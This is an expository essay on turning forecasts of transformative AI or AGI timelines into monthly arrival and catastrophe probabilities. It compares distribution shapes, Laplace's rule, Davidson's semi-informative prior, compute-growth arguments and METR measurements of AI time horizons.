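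All three curves in the next table are fitted to give a 10% chance of arrival by month 16.7 and a 50% chance by month 60. These months are the 10th and 50th percentiles of the lognormal with σ = 1.

| Probability of arrival | Lognormal | Gamma, shape 1.70 | Weibull, shape 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 0.002% | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| Year 1 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| Year 2 | 12.6% | 10.7% | 10.2% |
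| Year 10, if nothing has arrived in the first nine | 12% | 20% | 24% |
| After year 10 | 24% | 17% | 15% |

The two curves give first-year probabilities within about a percentage point of each other, but the Weibull's figure for next month is 80 times the lognormal's. They diverge again after ten years, when the Weibull gives twice the lognormal's risk if transformative AI has not yet arrived.

Data seldom determine which curve to use. NIST says that it is often difficult to choose between the Weibull and the lognormal from small samples, and there is no sample of transformative AI arrivals. Experience from other fields is also a poor guide. *Parametric Survival Models* (Rocke, 2024) warns that the lognormal's hazard is often unrealistic for medical and biological data. But people's risk of death rises as they age, and it isn't clear that transformative AI likewise becomes more likely to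 arrive the longer it takes.

What forecasters say provides some evidence about which curve matches their beliefs. A large survey of AI researchers in 2023 asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A lognormal through the first two answers reaches 90% only after 80 years. A gamma gets there in about 53 years and a Weibull in 48, both much closer to the researchers' own figure. (These are medians across many people, so they needn't match any single person's curve.)

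That result favours a thinner late tail than the lognormal's. One participant in *What's a good probability distribution family to use for AGI timelines?* instead called the lognormal a good first guess whose tails are too small at both ends. The suggested replacements included the log-logistic, a similar curve with heavier tails. Fitted to the same two percentiles as in the table, it gives 0.09% for next month, more than 40 times the lognormal's figure. The same participant guessed that even the best forecast built from detailed causes would score only slightly better than a simple curve. That may be true of a score for the arrival date as a whole, but it doesn't help someone who needs the figure for next month.

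### Leaving room for "never"

The lognormal, gamma and Weibull all assume that transformative AI arrives eventually. To allow for the possibility that it never does, choose a probability q for "never" and multiply the whole cumulative curve by 1 − q:

**F(t) = (1 − q) × F₀(t)**

F₀ is the original curve, which now describes only the cases in which AI arrives. If q is 10%, every monthly arrival probability falls by a tenth, and so does every catastrophe probability. The overall median also moves from month 60 to month 69, because F₀ must now reach 50/90, or about 56%, for the overall probability of arrival to reach 50%.

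A forecaster who wants to keep the overall median at 60 months has to shorten the median of F₀ to 52 months. The chance of arrival in the first year then rises from 5.4% to 6.4%, even though the forecaster is now less sure that AI will ever arrive. The chance of arrival in year 10, given no arrival in the first nine years, falls from 12% to 9%.

Respondents to the older survey in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* could name a year for each probability or tick "never". A "never" answer puts limits on q. Someone who gives a year for a 50% chance but ticks "never" for 90% must put the chance of AI never arriving at more than 10% and no more than 50%. Forecasters can answer the same question themselves before fitting a curve.

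### From percentiles to monthly figures

The first step is to write down two or three percentiles, including one within the next year or two if the aim is to estimate a near-term risk. The answers can depend on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, half the researchers named the year by which the chance would reach a given level, and the other half gave the chance by a given year. In Adamczewski's figures, the first group's median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. The second group's median chance at 20 years was only 30%, and it didn't reach 50% until 40 years. A forecaster should therefore try both questions and reconcile the answers before continuing.

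Suppose that, in the running example, a forecaster settles on a 10% chance by month 12 and a 50% chance by month 60. A lognormal fits both exactly if its width is:

**σ = ln(60/12) ÷ 1.2816 = 1.256**

The 1.2816 is the distance from the centre of a standard bell curve to its 10th percentile. In most spreadsheets, LOGNORM.DIST(k, LN(60), 1.256, TRUE) gives the cumulative probability for month k. Subtracting the figure for month k − 1 gives that month's arrival probability, and multiplying the result by 10% gives its catastrophe probability.

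A curve with only two adjustable numbers will usually miss at least one of three percentiles. Adamczewski found that earlier analyses of the survey handled this badly. They fitted gamma curves by minimising the squared error in the probabilities, which treats a gap of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. When the fit was poor, the curve often matched two points but was far from the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

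He recommends measuring the misfit with log loss, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, or using a flexible curve that passes through every point. The change made little difference to the survey's combined result. It can matter much more for a single forecaster, because there are no other forecasters' errors to offset theirs. The 10% point matters most for near-term risk.

The lognormal with σ = 1.256 gives 0.06% for month 1 and 1.16% for month 12. This twentyfold rise comes entirely from the choice of curve, because the forecaster didn't say how the first year's 10% divides among the months. A Weibull through the same two percentiles gives 0.57% for month 1, and an even split gives 0.83%.

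The lognormal's figure is so low because the formula measures time from today, when its hazard is zero, even though AI research began earlier. With σ = 1, next month's arrival probability is 0.002%. If time is measured from two years ago instead, with the median still 60 months from now and no arrival so far, that probability rises to 1.1%, about 500 times higher. A forecaster who refits the curve every month, measuring time from the new date, would always report almost no immediate risk.

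Anyone taking a monthly figure from a published curve also needs to know how much of its early probability the forecasters stated and how much the fitting added. In a forum comment, Atkinson describes fitting a gamma curve to each of a set of published AGI forecasts and then combining the curves. The combined curve gave a 10% probability of AGI by 2024, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2104, and it put slightly more probability on early dates than the original method did.

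If the probabilities for the first months look wrong, a forecaster can adjust the curve. A forecaster with good reason to rule out the next six months can use a shifted curve, which NIST describes as adding a waiting time before which no failure can occur. One who thinks transformative AI could arrive by surprise at any time can mix two curves, another idea from the forum thread. In the σ = 1 case, putting 90% of the weight on the lognormal and 10% on the constant hazard keeps the median at 60 months and raises the probability of arrival in the first year only from 5.4% to 6.1%. But it raises next month's arrival probability from 0.002% to 0.12%, and next month's catastrophe probability to about 1 in 8,600.

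A third remedy is to assume a constant hazard within each of a few long periods, rather than a named curve. NIST notes that constant rates over each week or month can approximate any failure-rate curve, and the same idea works with longer periods. Suppose the forecaster adds a 90% chance by month 180 to the two earlier percentiles. The hazard must then be 0.87% a month in the first year, 1.22% from month 13 to month 60, and 1.33% from month 61 to month 180. The jumps between periods are unrealistic, but the method matches all three percentiles without making the hazard near zero in the first month. It gives a catastrophe probability of 0.087% for next month, or about 1 in 1,100. This is the safest method for most people who have only percentiles.

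The far tail also needs checking. The lognormal with σ = 1.256 doesn't reach 90% until month 300, so it doesn't match a forecast of a 90% chance by month 180. The Weibull comes much closer, reaching 90% in month 167. An error in the tail barely changes the estimate of next month's risk, but it distorts the estimate of monthly risk if transformative AI still hasn't arrived after ten years.

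## What months without arrival say about the next month

If researchers have looked for something for a long time without finding it, it is probably hard to find, so the chance of finding it next month should be lower than it seemed when they began. A forecaster who accepts this lowers the hazard as months pass without arrival. Under a uniform distribution, the hazard instead rises as the end date approaches. How far the hazard should fall depends on how hard the search seemed at the outset and how confident forecasters were in that judgment.

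### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and assumed every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely before any observations.

With AGI, every trial so far has failed. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all values of p, that comes to 1/(n + 1), and the average for n + 1 failures is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that the next trial also fails, (n + 1)/(n + 2). So:

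**chance of success in the next trial, after n failures = 1/(n + 2)**

Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then taking the share of successes, gives the same answer. By most accounts, AI research began in 1956 at a conference at Dartmouth College. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) counts 65 failed years up to 2021, which puts the chance of AGI arriving in 2022 at 1/67, or about 1.5%.

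The same algebra gives a well-known rule of thumb that something that has gone on for a while has an even chance of going on for about as long again. After n failures, the chance of at least n more is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is just over a half. By this rule, AGI had an even chance of not arriving before about 2087. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* warns against the rule with the example of a building that has stood for a month. We wouldn't expect it to come down within another month, because we know that buildings usually stand for years. The rule works only when the time elapsed is the main thing we know about how long something will last.

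### The answer depends on the length of a trial

Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however long that trial is. The table applies it to AGI with four different trial lengths.

| Length of a trial | Arrival within the first 30 years | Arrival in the next 30 years, after 60 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99.99% | 33% |
| 1 month | 99.7% | 33% |
| 1 year | 97% | 33% |
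| 30 years | 50% | 25% |

There is no reason in AI research to prefer days to years as the unit, but under Laplace's rule the choice determines whether AGI was nearly certain by 1986 or had a 50% chance. In the forum thread where Open Philanthropy announced Davidson's work, a commenter argued that the unit stops mattering after enough time without AGI. Assuming no AGI before 2028, he found a chance of about 10% by 2036 whether he counted in days or years. Davidson agreed, but noted that the answers converge only after so many trials without AGI that Laplace's rule would have made its arrival by then almost certain.

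Counting trials in months rather than years makes little difference to the estimate of next month's risk. Spreading the 1/67 for 2022 over twelve months gives 0.124% a month, and counting 780 failed months directly gives 1/782, or 0.128%. The rule's starting estimate is a bigger problem. Someone who used the rule in 1956 with one-year trials would have put the chance of AGI within ten years at 91%. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast, and a more sensible starting estimate would give a lower figure today.

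### Davidson's semi-informative prior

In 2021 Davidson proposed replacing Laplace's 50% with an estimate based on how long comparable projects have taken. A forecaster using his method chooses four inputs: the chance that the first trial succeeds, how firmly to hold that estimate, the date when serious effort began, and what counts as a trial. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and n trials have failed, then:

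**chance of success in the next trial = 1/(N + n/v)**

The v is the number of "virtual successes", which measures how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. Setting N = 2 and v = 1 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central choices are N = 300 and v = 1, with one-year trials starting after 1956. After 65 failed years, the chance for the next year is:

**1/(300 + 65) = 1/365, or 0.27%**

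That is about 0.023% a month. With the running example's conditional catastrophe risk of 10%, the monthly catastrophe probability is about 1 in 44,000.

Sixty-five years of failure lowered the annual chance of success by only 18%, from 1/300 to 1/365, and five more would lower it to 1/370. Decades of failure are weak evidence against a project expected to take centuries. Under Laplace's rule, which starts at 1/2, the same 65 years lower the chance to 1/67.

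The first-trial probability matters most, and it is estimated from loose comparisons. Coefficient Giving lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields have achieved, with a median time of 75 years, but the list leaves out failures. Notable mathematical conjectures give a first-trial probability of about 1/170. Changes on the scale of the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions are rare enough to suggest a ceiling of about 1/130. Davidson chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 based on these and one other comparison. If each trial is a calendar year, that range gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

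The number of virtual successes, v, matters less if it stays within a reasonable range. Suppose the starting estimate is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. The estimate falls to 1/105 with v = 10, to 1/150 with v = 1, and to 1/600 with v = 0.1. Davidson finds the last drop far too large because 50 years without success would not be very surprising. He prefers values from 0.5 to 1. The start date matters little when the first-trial probability is low. If that probability is 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, raises the chance of success by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%.

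Besides treating each calendar year as a trial, Davidson also treats each 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers have done, or in the computing power used for the largest AI system so far, as a trial. Both were growing fast, so a calendar year contains more trials under these definitions.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
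| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Weighted combination | 1% | 8% | 18% |

All these figures are probabilities of AGI by the end of 2036, given none by the end of 2020. The central combination initially gives each definition a weight of 30% and puts the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. It then shifts weight away from the definitions that had given AGI by 2020 the highest probability.

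If one also assumes no AGI by the end of 2025, the central 8% falls to 4.6%. Extending the assumption to the end of 2028 lowers it to about 4%. Most of the fall comes from having fewer years left before 2036, so the update on failure is small. Spread evenly, the monthly probability hardly changes with the extra years of non-arrival. It is 0.042% for 8% over 192 months, 0.035% for 4.6% over 132 months, and 0.042% for 4% over 96 months, and the differences are mostly rounding.

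### What the prior leaves out

Davidson asked what someone could reasonably believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and afterwards received only annual figures for researchers and computing power, plus the news that AGI had not arrived. That person would know nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson thought leaving out this information made his near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of 2021 were far from AGI. As AI systems become more capable, the same omission could make the prior too low.

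Epoch AI judged in 2022 that the choice of comparisons "makes a really big difference" to the result, and that it is dubious to assume that every trial has the same chance of success. It still agreed with Davidson's main conclusion that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it by 2036. On his figures, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must either have expected AGI to be very hard from the start or be relying on evidence outside the model.

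The sharpest criticism in the forum thread was that Davidson may have counted the failure to build AGI twice. He lowered the first-trial probability because AGI is "highly ambitious", and then lowered the estimate again for 65 years without success. The commenter objected that those 65 years of failure are how we know AGI is highly ambitious. Davidson replied that the description would have been fair in 1956, since AGI would automate nearly all labour. But he conceded that knowing about the failure might have influenced his range, which would make it too conservative. If an unbiased forecaster in 1956 would have chosen 1/100 instead of 1/300, the chance of AGI in the year after 65 failures would be 1/165, more than double Davidson's figure.

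The uniform version of the running example gives transformative AI a 0.83% chance of arriving next month, about 20 times the 0.042% from Davidson's central estimate. A forecaster with a median of 60 months must therefore be relying mainly on evidence about AI itself, with little weight on the length of the wait since 1956. That is legitimate, but it means that a few more months without arrival will change the forecast little unless the forecaster is very unsure of the hazard.

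### Why doubt about the hazard makes it fall

Suppose a forecaster thinks the monthly chance of arrival is constant but can't decide between 3% and 0.1%. With equal weight on each, the chance for next month is the average, 1.55%. The average falls as months pass without an arrival, even though neither figure changes, because a long wait is more likely if the true figure is 0.1%, so the forecaster gives that figure more weight.

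After 24 months, the chance of no arrival is 0.97^24, or 48%, under the higher hazard and 0.999^24, or 98%, under the lower one. The weight on 3% is therefore 48/(48 + 98), or 33%, and the average is:

**33% × 3% + 67% × 0.1% = 1.06%**

| Months without arrival | Weight on the 3% hazard | Hazard for next month | Uniform distribution's hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.55% | 0.83% |
| 12 | 41% | 1.30% | 0.93% |
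| 24 | 33% | 1.06% | 1.04% |
| 60 | 15% | 0.52% | 1.67% |
| 120 | 3% | 0.18% | none: the end date has passed |

With a conditional catastrophe risk of 10%, the catastrophe probability for the coming month falls from 0.155% at the start to 0.052% after five years. Under the uniform distribution, it doubles over the same period, from 0.083% to 0.167%. After two years without arrival, the two forecasters would give almost the same figure for the next month, then revise it in opposite directions.

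The two forecasters disagree because they are unsure about different things. The uniform forecaster assumes AI will arrive by an end date and is unsure only of the month. The mixture forecaster has no deadline and is still learning how hard the problem is. The uniform case is like waiting for a bus that runs every ten minutes, while the mixture is more like waiting at a stop that may no longer be in service.

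The size of the fall has a simple formula when each candidate hazard is constant:

**fall after one month without arrival = variance of the hazard ÷ (1 − average hazard)**

The variance measures how far apart the candidate hazards are. Here each lies 1.45 percentage points from the average, so the variance is 0.0145², or 0.00021, and the first month without arrival lowers the estimated hazard by about 0.02 percentage points. The constant-hazard model assumes the forecaster is certain of the hazard, so the variance is zero and the estimate never falls. The fall is small for Davidson's prior because its candidate annual chances mostly lie within a fraction of a percentage point of one another.

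Averaging several forecasts of the hazard with the same weights every month leads to contradictions. In an example from Coefficient Giving, a man faces a button that either never makes a sound or makes one on half of all presses, and he thinks these are equally likely. If he never changes those weights, he gives each press a 25% chance of making a sound, which adds up to a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. That contradicts his belief that there is a 50% chance the button can never make a sound.

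Another candidate is that AGI is impossible, which makes the hazard zero. Davidson gave this a 20% weight at the start and combined it with Laplace's rule. By 2020 its weight had risen above 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was below 2%. When he replaced Laplace's rule with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the weight on "impossible" rose only to 29%, and the chance by 2036 was 6.3%. Laplace's rule gave the lower forecast because it started out more optimistic, so decades of failure counted more heavily against it.

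### When a long wait is weak evidence

Years without AGI are weak evidence against its arriving soon if hardly anyone was trying to build it. People have arguably wanted to automate their work since about 5000 BC, but technology advanced very slowly for most of that time. Coefficient Giving weights each year by its technological progress, so all the years before 1956 count as only 139 modern ones. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this gives a 3.1% chance of AGI by 2036. Weighting every year since 5000 BC equally would add nearly 7,000 years of failure and lower the chance to 0.22%.

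The same problem arises within the modern period. If the number of researchers grows by 11% a year, the rate Davidson used for AI, the latest seven years contain just over half of all the work ever done. The wait since 1956 is then weaker evidence against early arrival than its length suggests, because little of the work was done in most of those years. Effort may also change from one month to the next, and past months without arrival are a poor guide to a month with a different level of effort.

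When progress is visible, elapsed time can be almost irrelevant to a forecast. Coefficient Giving considers its own framework of little use where people can measure how much of the work is done, as with the number of transistors on a chip, or where clear signs would appear well in advance. People don't forecast the large-scale settlement of Mars, for example, by counting the years that have passed without it.

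Progress could also reverse the direction of the update. If AGI requires several advances, the hazard is near zero at first and rises as researchers complete them. Coefficient Giving simulated such models and found that after about 50 years their annual chances were within a factor of two of those from the simple version. However, the simulations assumed no knowledge of how many advances were still missing. That knowledge can matter enormously. By Laplace's rule, a single missing advance that researchers had sought since 1956 had a 20% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2036. If three independent advances were missing, the chance of getting all of them was 0.8%. (Real advances are seldom independent, since whatever solves one problem often helps with the others.)

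One objection from the forum thread is that if AGI had arrived early and been highly dangerous, there might be nobody left to notice, so survivors can infer less from its absence than it seems. In the running example, correcting for this effect raises the mixture's hazard after 24 months only from 1.06% to 1.09%, because nine in ten early arrivals would have left survivors even if every catastrophe killed everyone at once.

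The other objection is that interest in AI forecasting grows as AGI approaches. If the number of people asking the question doubles repeatedly until AGI arrives, a person picked at random from all who ever ask would probably live within about one doubling period of AGI. This holds only if the surge in interest ends with AGI. People living through a surge that ended in disappointment would see the same growth, so the argument gives little reason to change next month's figure.

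### Counting waiting and progress once each

A forecaster can use both kinds of evidence by updating in two steps. They first update only on the fact that nothing has arrived. They then update on the observed progress, using its probability under each candidate hazard, *given* that nothing had arrived.

After 24 months without arrival, the forecaster who was torn between monthly hazards of 3% and 0.1% puts 33% of the weight on 3%, or odds of about 0.49 to 1. The forecaster thinks AI systems had a 60% chance of passing a difficult milestone in that time if the hazard was 3% and a 20% chance if it was 0.1%, in both cases assuming no arrival. If they passed it, the odds triple to about 1.48 to 1. That puts 60% of the weight on 3% and raises the overall hazard from 1.06% to 1.83%, which is higher than before the wait began. If they failed, the overall hazard falls to 0.67%.

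Each month without arrival lowers the odds on the higher hazard by only about 3%, so it takes about 37 of them to cancel one such milestone. Someone revising a monthly estimate should therefore focus mostly on judging what the progress means, although the 60% and 20% figures are much harder to defend than the calculation for months without arrival.

A forecaster can double count the 24 quiet months in several ways. One is to set the milestone's probability under the 3% hazard below 60%, reasoning that if transformative AI were really so close, it would have arrived by now. Another is to treat "today's systems fall short of AGI" as wholly new evidence, when it implies that AGI hasn't arrived, which the forecaster has already counted. Only how far short the systems fall and how fast the gap is closing are new information.

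Dates can cause the same error. Someone who decided in 2021 that current systems ruled out AGI before 2026, and so adopted the 4.6% figure, had already counted 2021 to 2025 as years without AGI. Reaching 2026 without AGI gave them no reason to lower the estimate again.

Milestones can also overlap. If one new model passes three similar tests in the same week, then once the first result is known, the other two are likely under either hazard. Tripling the odds for each result would multiply them by 27, when the evidence may justify little more than a factor of three.

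## What growth in computing power and research says about the shape

The computing power behind the largest AI systems grew about tenfold every four or five years between 1952 and 2010, and roughly every fourteen months after that. These rates follow from Epoch AI data that the researcher Carl Shulman cited in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that AGI is much more likely to arrive in any given year now than for most of the field's history, because researchers are moving so quickly through the range of possible amounts of computing power. If he is right, the monthly chance of AGI arriving should fall when the growth slows.

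### Counting orders of magnitude

Nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs, but Shulman thinks the amount has rough limits. Enough to run a fruit fly's brain for a minute, which is about what early AI researchers had, is surely too little. Enough to repeat evolution by brute force is surely sufficient. In the 2000s, he would have spread his probability fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude in between, with less on the amounts reachable in the next five or ten years because nothing then looked close to AGI. He expected the current scale-up to cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude within a decade or so. Someone with an even spread should then put about half of their probability on AGI arriving in that decade, assuming people can build it at all.

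An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If each has the same chance of containing the required amount, then:

**monthly arrival probability = probability per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude crossed per month**

Suppose computing power grows 5x a year, which is 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.5 in 60 months. If the running example's 50% chance of arrival in that time is spread evenly over those 3.5 orders of magnitude, each one accounts for 14.3 percentage points. Computing power grows by 0.058 orders of magnitude a month, so the monthly arrival probability is 0.83%, the same as under the uniform distribution. Steady exponential growth therefore gives a reason to treat months alike, which ignorance alone couldn't provide.

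If growth drops to 1.5x a year after month 60, it covers 0.18 orders of magnitude a year. The monthly arrival probability falls to 0.21% and the monthly catastrophe probability to 0.021%. The hazard falls from 1.6% in month 60 to 0.42% in month 61, and the remaining half of the arrival probability is spread over almost 20 years instead of five. If growth drops after month 36 instead, the median arrival moves from month 60 to month 131.

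A gradual slowdown produces a right-skewed distribution.

| Year | Growth in computing power | Arrival probability, judged from today | Chance of arrival that year, if none before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5x | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 4x | 8.6% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 3x | 6.8% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 2x | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 1.5x | 2.5% | 3.6% |

Computing power keeps growing throughout the table, so a forecaster who looked only at the size of the largest systems would miss the decline.

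### "This decade or bust"

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Shulman, made a related case in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025). He called AGI timelines "very lognormal", with a high chance this decade and a much lower yearly chance afterwards. The computing power used to train leading systems had been growing more than 4x a year, and he argued that limits on chips, electricity and the share of the world economy spent on training would all prevent this growth from continuing past 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, where researchers would already have made the easiest discoveries.

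The cost of training supports his argument. If a training run costs $1 billion today and the computing power that a dollar buys rises by 35% a year, using five times as much computing power each year would raise the cost of a run to about $700 billion after five years. Few companies could pay that unless AI were already earning enormous sums.

Better algorithms could partly offset a slowdown in hardware growth. If they triple what each unit of computing power can do every year, 5x annual growth in hardware becomes 15x annual growth in effective computing power. If hardware growth then slows to 1.5x a year, the monthly arrival probability falls by about 45%, compared with 75% if only hardware counts. If algorithmic gains also slow to 1.5x a year, it falls by 70%. Patel expects both to slow, partly because easy discoveries run out.

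A lognormal fits the drop he describes poorly, because with σ = 1 and a median of 60 months, its hazard falls by only a fifth between month 60 and month 120. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does in any white-collar work, but he was pessimistic about transformative AI in the next few years. If the yearly chance collapses after 2030, most of the probability before 2032 has to fall in the last years of this decade. A forecaster who agrees with him should set a separate, higher hazard for those years and a lower one afterwards.

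### Does the level of computing power matter, or its growth?

In Shulman's model, the requirement is a threshold. If computing power stopped growing, the monthly chance would drop to zero because nothing new would come within reach. A participant in the forum thread on distribution families proposed that the hazard is instead proportional to the computing power available. Each experiment would then be like a lottery ticket, and researchers with a constant budget would still have a chance of success every month.

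With 5x annual growth and a median of 60 months, this hazard starts at 0.003% a month and reaches about 8% in month 60. The distribution is left-skewed, with a cumulative probability of 10% by month 46, 50% by month 60 and 99% by month 74. If growth slowed to 1.5x a year after month 60, the hazard would keep rising, but more slowly.

Another participant objected that anyone using such a model should be very unsure of the growth rate, and so should average over many curves. Suppose growth from now on is equally likely to be 5x or 1.5x a year, starting from the same hazard. The date by which arrival is 90% likely moves from month 69 to month 222, while the 10% date moves only from month 46 to month 52, so most of the added spread is on the late side. People can reduce part of this uncertainty by measuring how fast computing power is growing, but the number that links computing power to the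 hazard is much harder to learn.

The truth probably lies between these models. Researchers make discoveries on fixed budgets, but some abilities have appeared only in larger systems. A slowdown is therefore a reason to lower the monthly estimate, but the 75% reduction in the worked example is close to the largest this argument can justify.

### If the missing input is ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on AI alignment, accepts Shulman's inference only if *all* the necessary inputs are growing fast. He thinks that AGI also needs deep ideas about intelligence, and that few people are looking for them. Many new researchers instead enlarge and vary existing systems. When ideas build on one another, adding people also barely speeds up the work. Unless only a few such ideas are missing, fast growth in computing power doesn't show that AGI is near.

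Soon after Shulman's interview, Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3–10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40–45% in the 45 years or so after that. Using the middle of those ranges, the chance is about 0.04% a month in the first period and 0.08% in the second. He thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2037 than in 2027 because some researchers would turn to deeper questions once larger systems stopped bringing gains. Patel, by contrast, expects the yearly chance of AGI to fall when rapid scaling ends.

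The alignment researcher Abram Demski argued against him in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, giving roughly even odds of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029. He pointed out that companies had already changed their methods twice when simple scaling was no longer enough, first by training on human feedback and then by training models to reason on problems with checkable answers. Researchers can also retry problems they fail to solve, and they needn't find every missing idea themselves, because AI that is good enough at research could find the rest.

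Benson-Tilsen's evidence included AI's poor performance on novel tasks, and Demski agreed that the systems available then often failed when asked to prove new theorems. That evidence has weakened. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that AI has since helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI). However, a good new idea about intelligence may be harder to check than a proof. A forecaster who gives equal weight to 0.83% a month from computing power and 0.04% from missing ideas would get about 0.44%, which puts next month's catastrophe probability at 1 in 2,300 in the running example.

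### Several stages in a row

Suppose AGI needs three advances in sequence, instead of the two in the earlier gamma example, and each stage has a constant hazard and an average length of 20 months. The average total wait is then 60 months, and the median is about 53. The hazard of AGI arriving again starts near zero. If AGI still hasn't arrived after a long wait, the first two stages have probably finished, so the hazard approaches that of a single stage, just under 5% a month.

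| Month | Chance of arrival that month, if none before |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% |
| 12 | 0.5% |
| 24 | 1.2% |
| 60 | 2.6% |
| 120 | 3.5% |
| 240 | 4.1% |

These figures assume that nobody can tell when a stage finishes. If people can, the number of stages left matters far more than the arrival date. The chance of arrival next month is 0.002% with three stages left, 0.12% with two and 4.9% with one. Benson-Tilsen suggested averaging over different numbers of stages and then adjusting for how many people do original research. With equal weight on one, two and three remaining stages, the chance of arrival next month averages 1.7%, nearly all of it from the one-stage case. Defending a very low monthly risk therefore requires confidence that several stages remain.

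A 2023 paper, discussed in the forum thread *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, took reasoning by steps much further. To count as transformative, AI had to be able to do nearly any human task for $25 an hour or less. The paper gave a 60% chance of finding the necessary algorithms by 2043, a 40% chance of training them fast enough, and a 16% chance of running them cheaply enough. Those three alone multiply to 3.8%, and including the other steps lowers the result to 0.4%. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is 0.0017% a month, about 1/500 of the running example's figure.

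A critic in the thread called the case "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it required every step to succeed when success at one could make up for failure at another. Very efficient algorithms, for example, would reduce the need for cheap hardware. AI could also speed up research before it could do physical work, and so help with the remaining steps. One of the paper's authors replied that each probability already assumed success at the earlier steps. Multiplying such probabilities is correct, and assuming earlier success can change the total a lot. Five steps at 50% each give 3%, but if the first stays at 50% and each of the other four has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the total is 20%.

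The reply doesn't cover routes that skip a step, but the author defended the steps themselves. He said that 20 years isn't long and that much training has to happen in the real world, as with self-driving cars, where companies can't simply run more copies in a simulator.

Timing creates another problem. The first five steps had only about a 1% chance of finishing before 2043, so if they did, it would most likely be shortly before the deadline. The paper gave a 62% chance that events such as wars would then derail progress, even though a few months or years leave much less time for a derailment than two decades. A forecaster who multiplies stages therefore needs to say when each one is likely to finish, especially if the aim is a monthly figure.

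### Is the hazard rising?

Much of the recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that by November 2026 it was doubling every 3.6 months and had reached about a work week.

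Shulman's method also works for task length. If transformative AI requires some unknown time horizon, and each doubling is equally likely to reach it, the monthly probability of arrival depends on the number of doublings per month. Going from a little under two doublings a year to 3.3 would raise that probability by roughly 70% or more. The probability would stay flat at any steady rate of doubling and rise only if doubling sped up.

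Measurements of the longest time horizons are uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than 40. A work week is about 40 hours, so progress seems to have been near the fast end of that forecast.

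METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". The exponential trend continued, but AI did worse when the work required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. AI systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to research is one of the last stages to be automated, these results matter more than another doubling of the time horizon on coding tasks.

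Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even the coding results are misleading. In the data he used on real work inside AI companies, AI could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI at an 80% success rate. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

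A fixed 33-fold gap would be only five doublings, or 18 months at the November rate. It would delay arrival without changing how the monthly chance grows. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. If that continues, the monthly chance may be rising little or not at all. But this evidence covers only four months at one company.

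### AI that speeds up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

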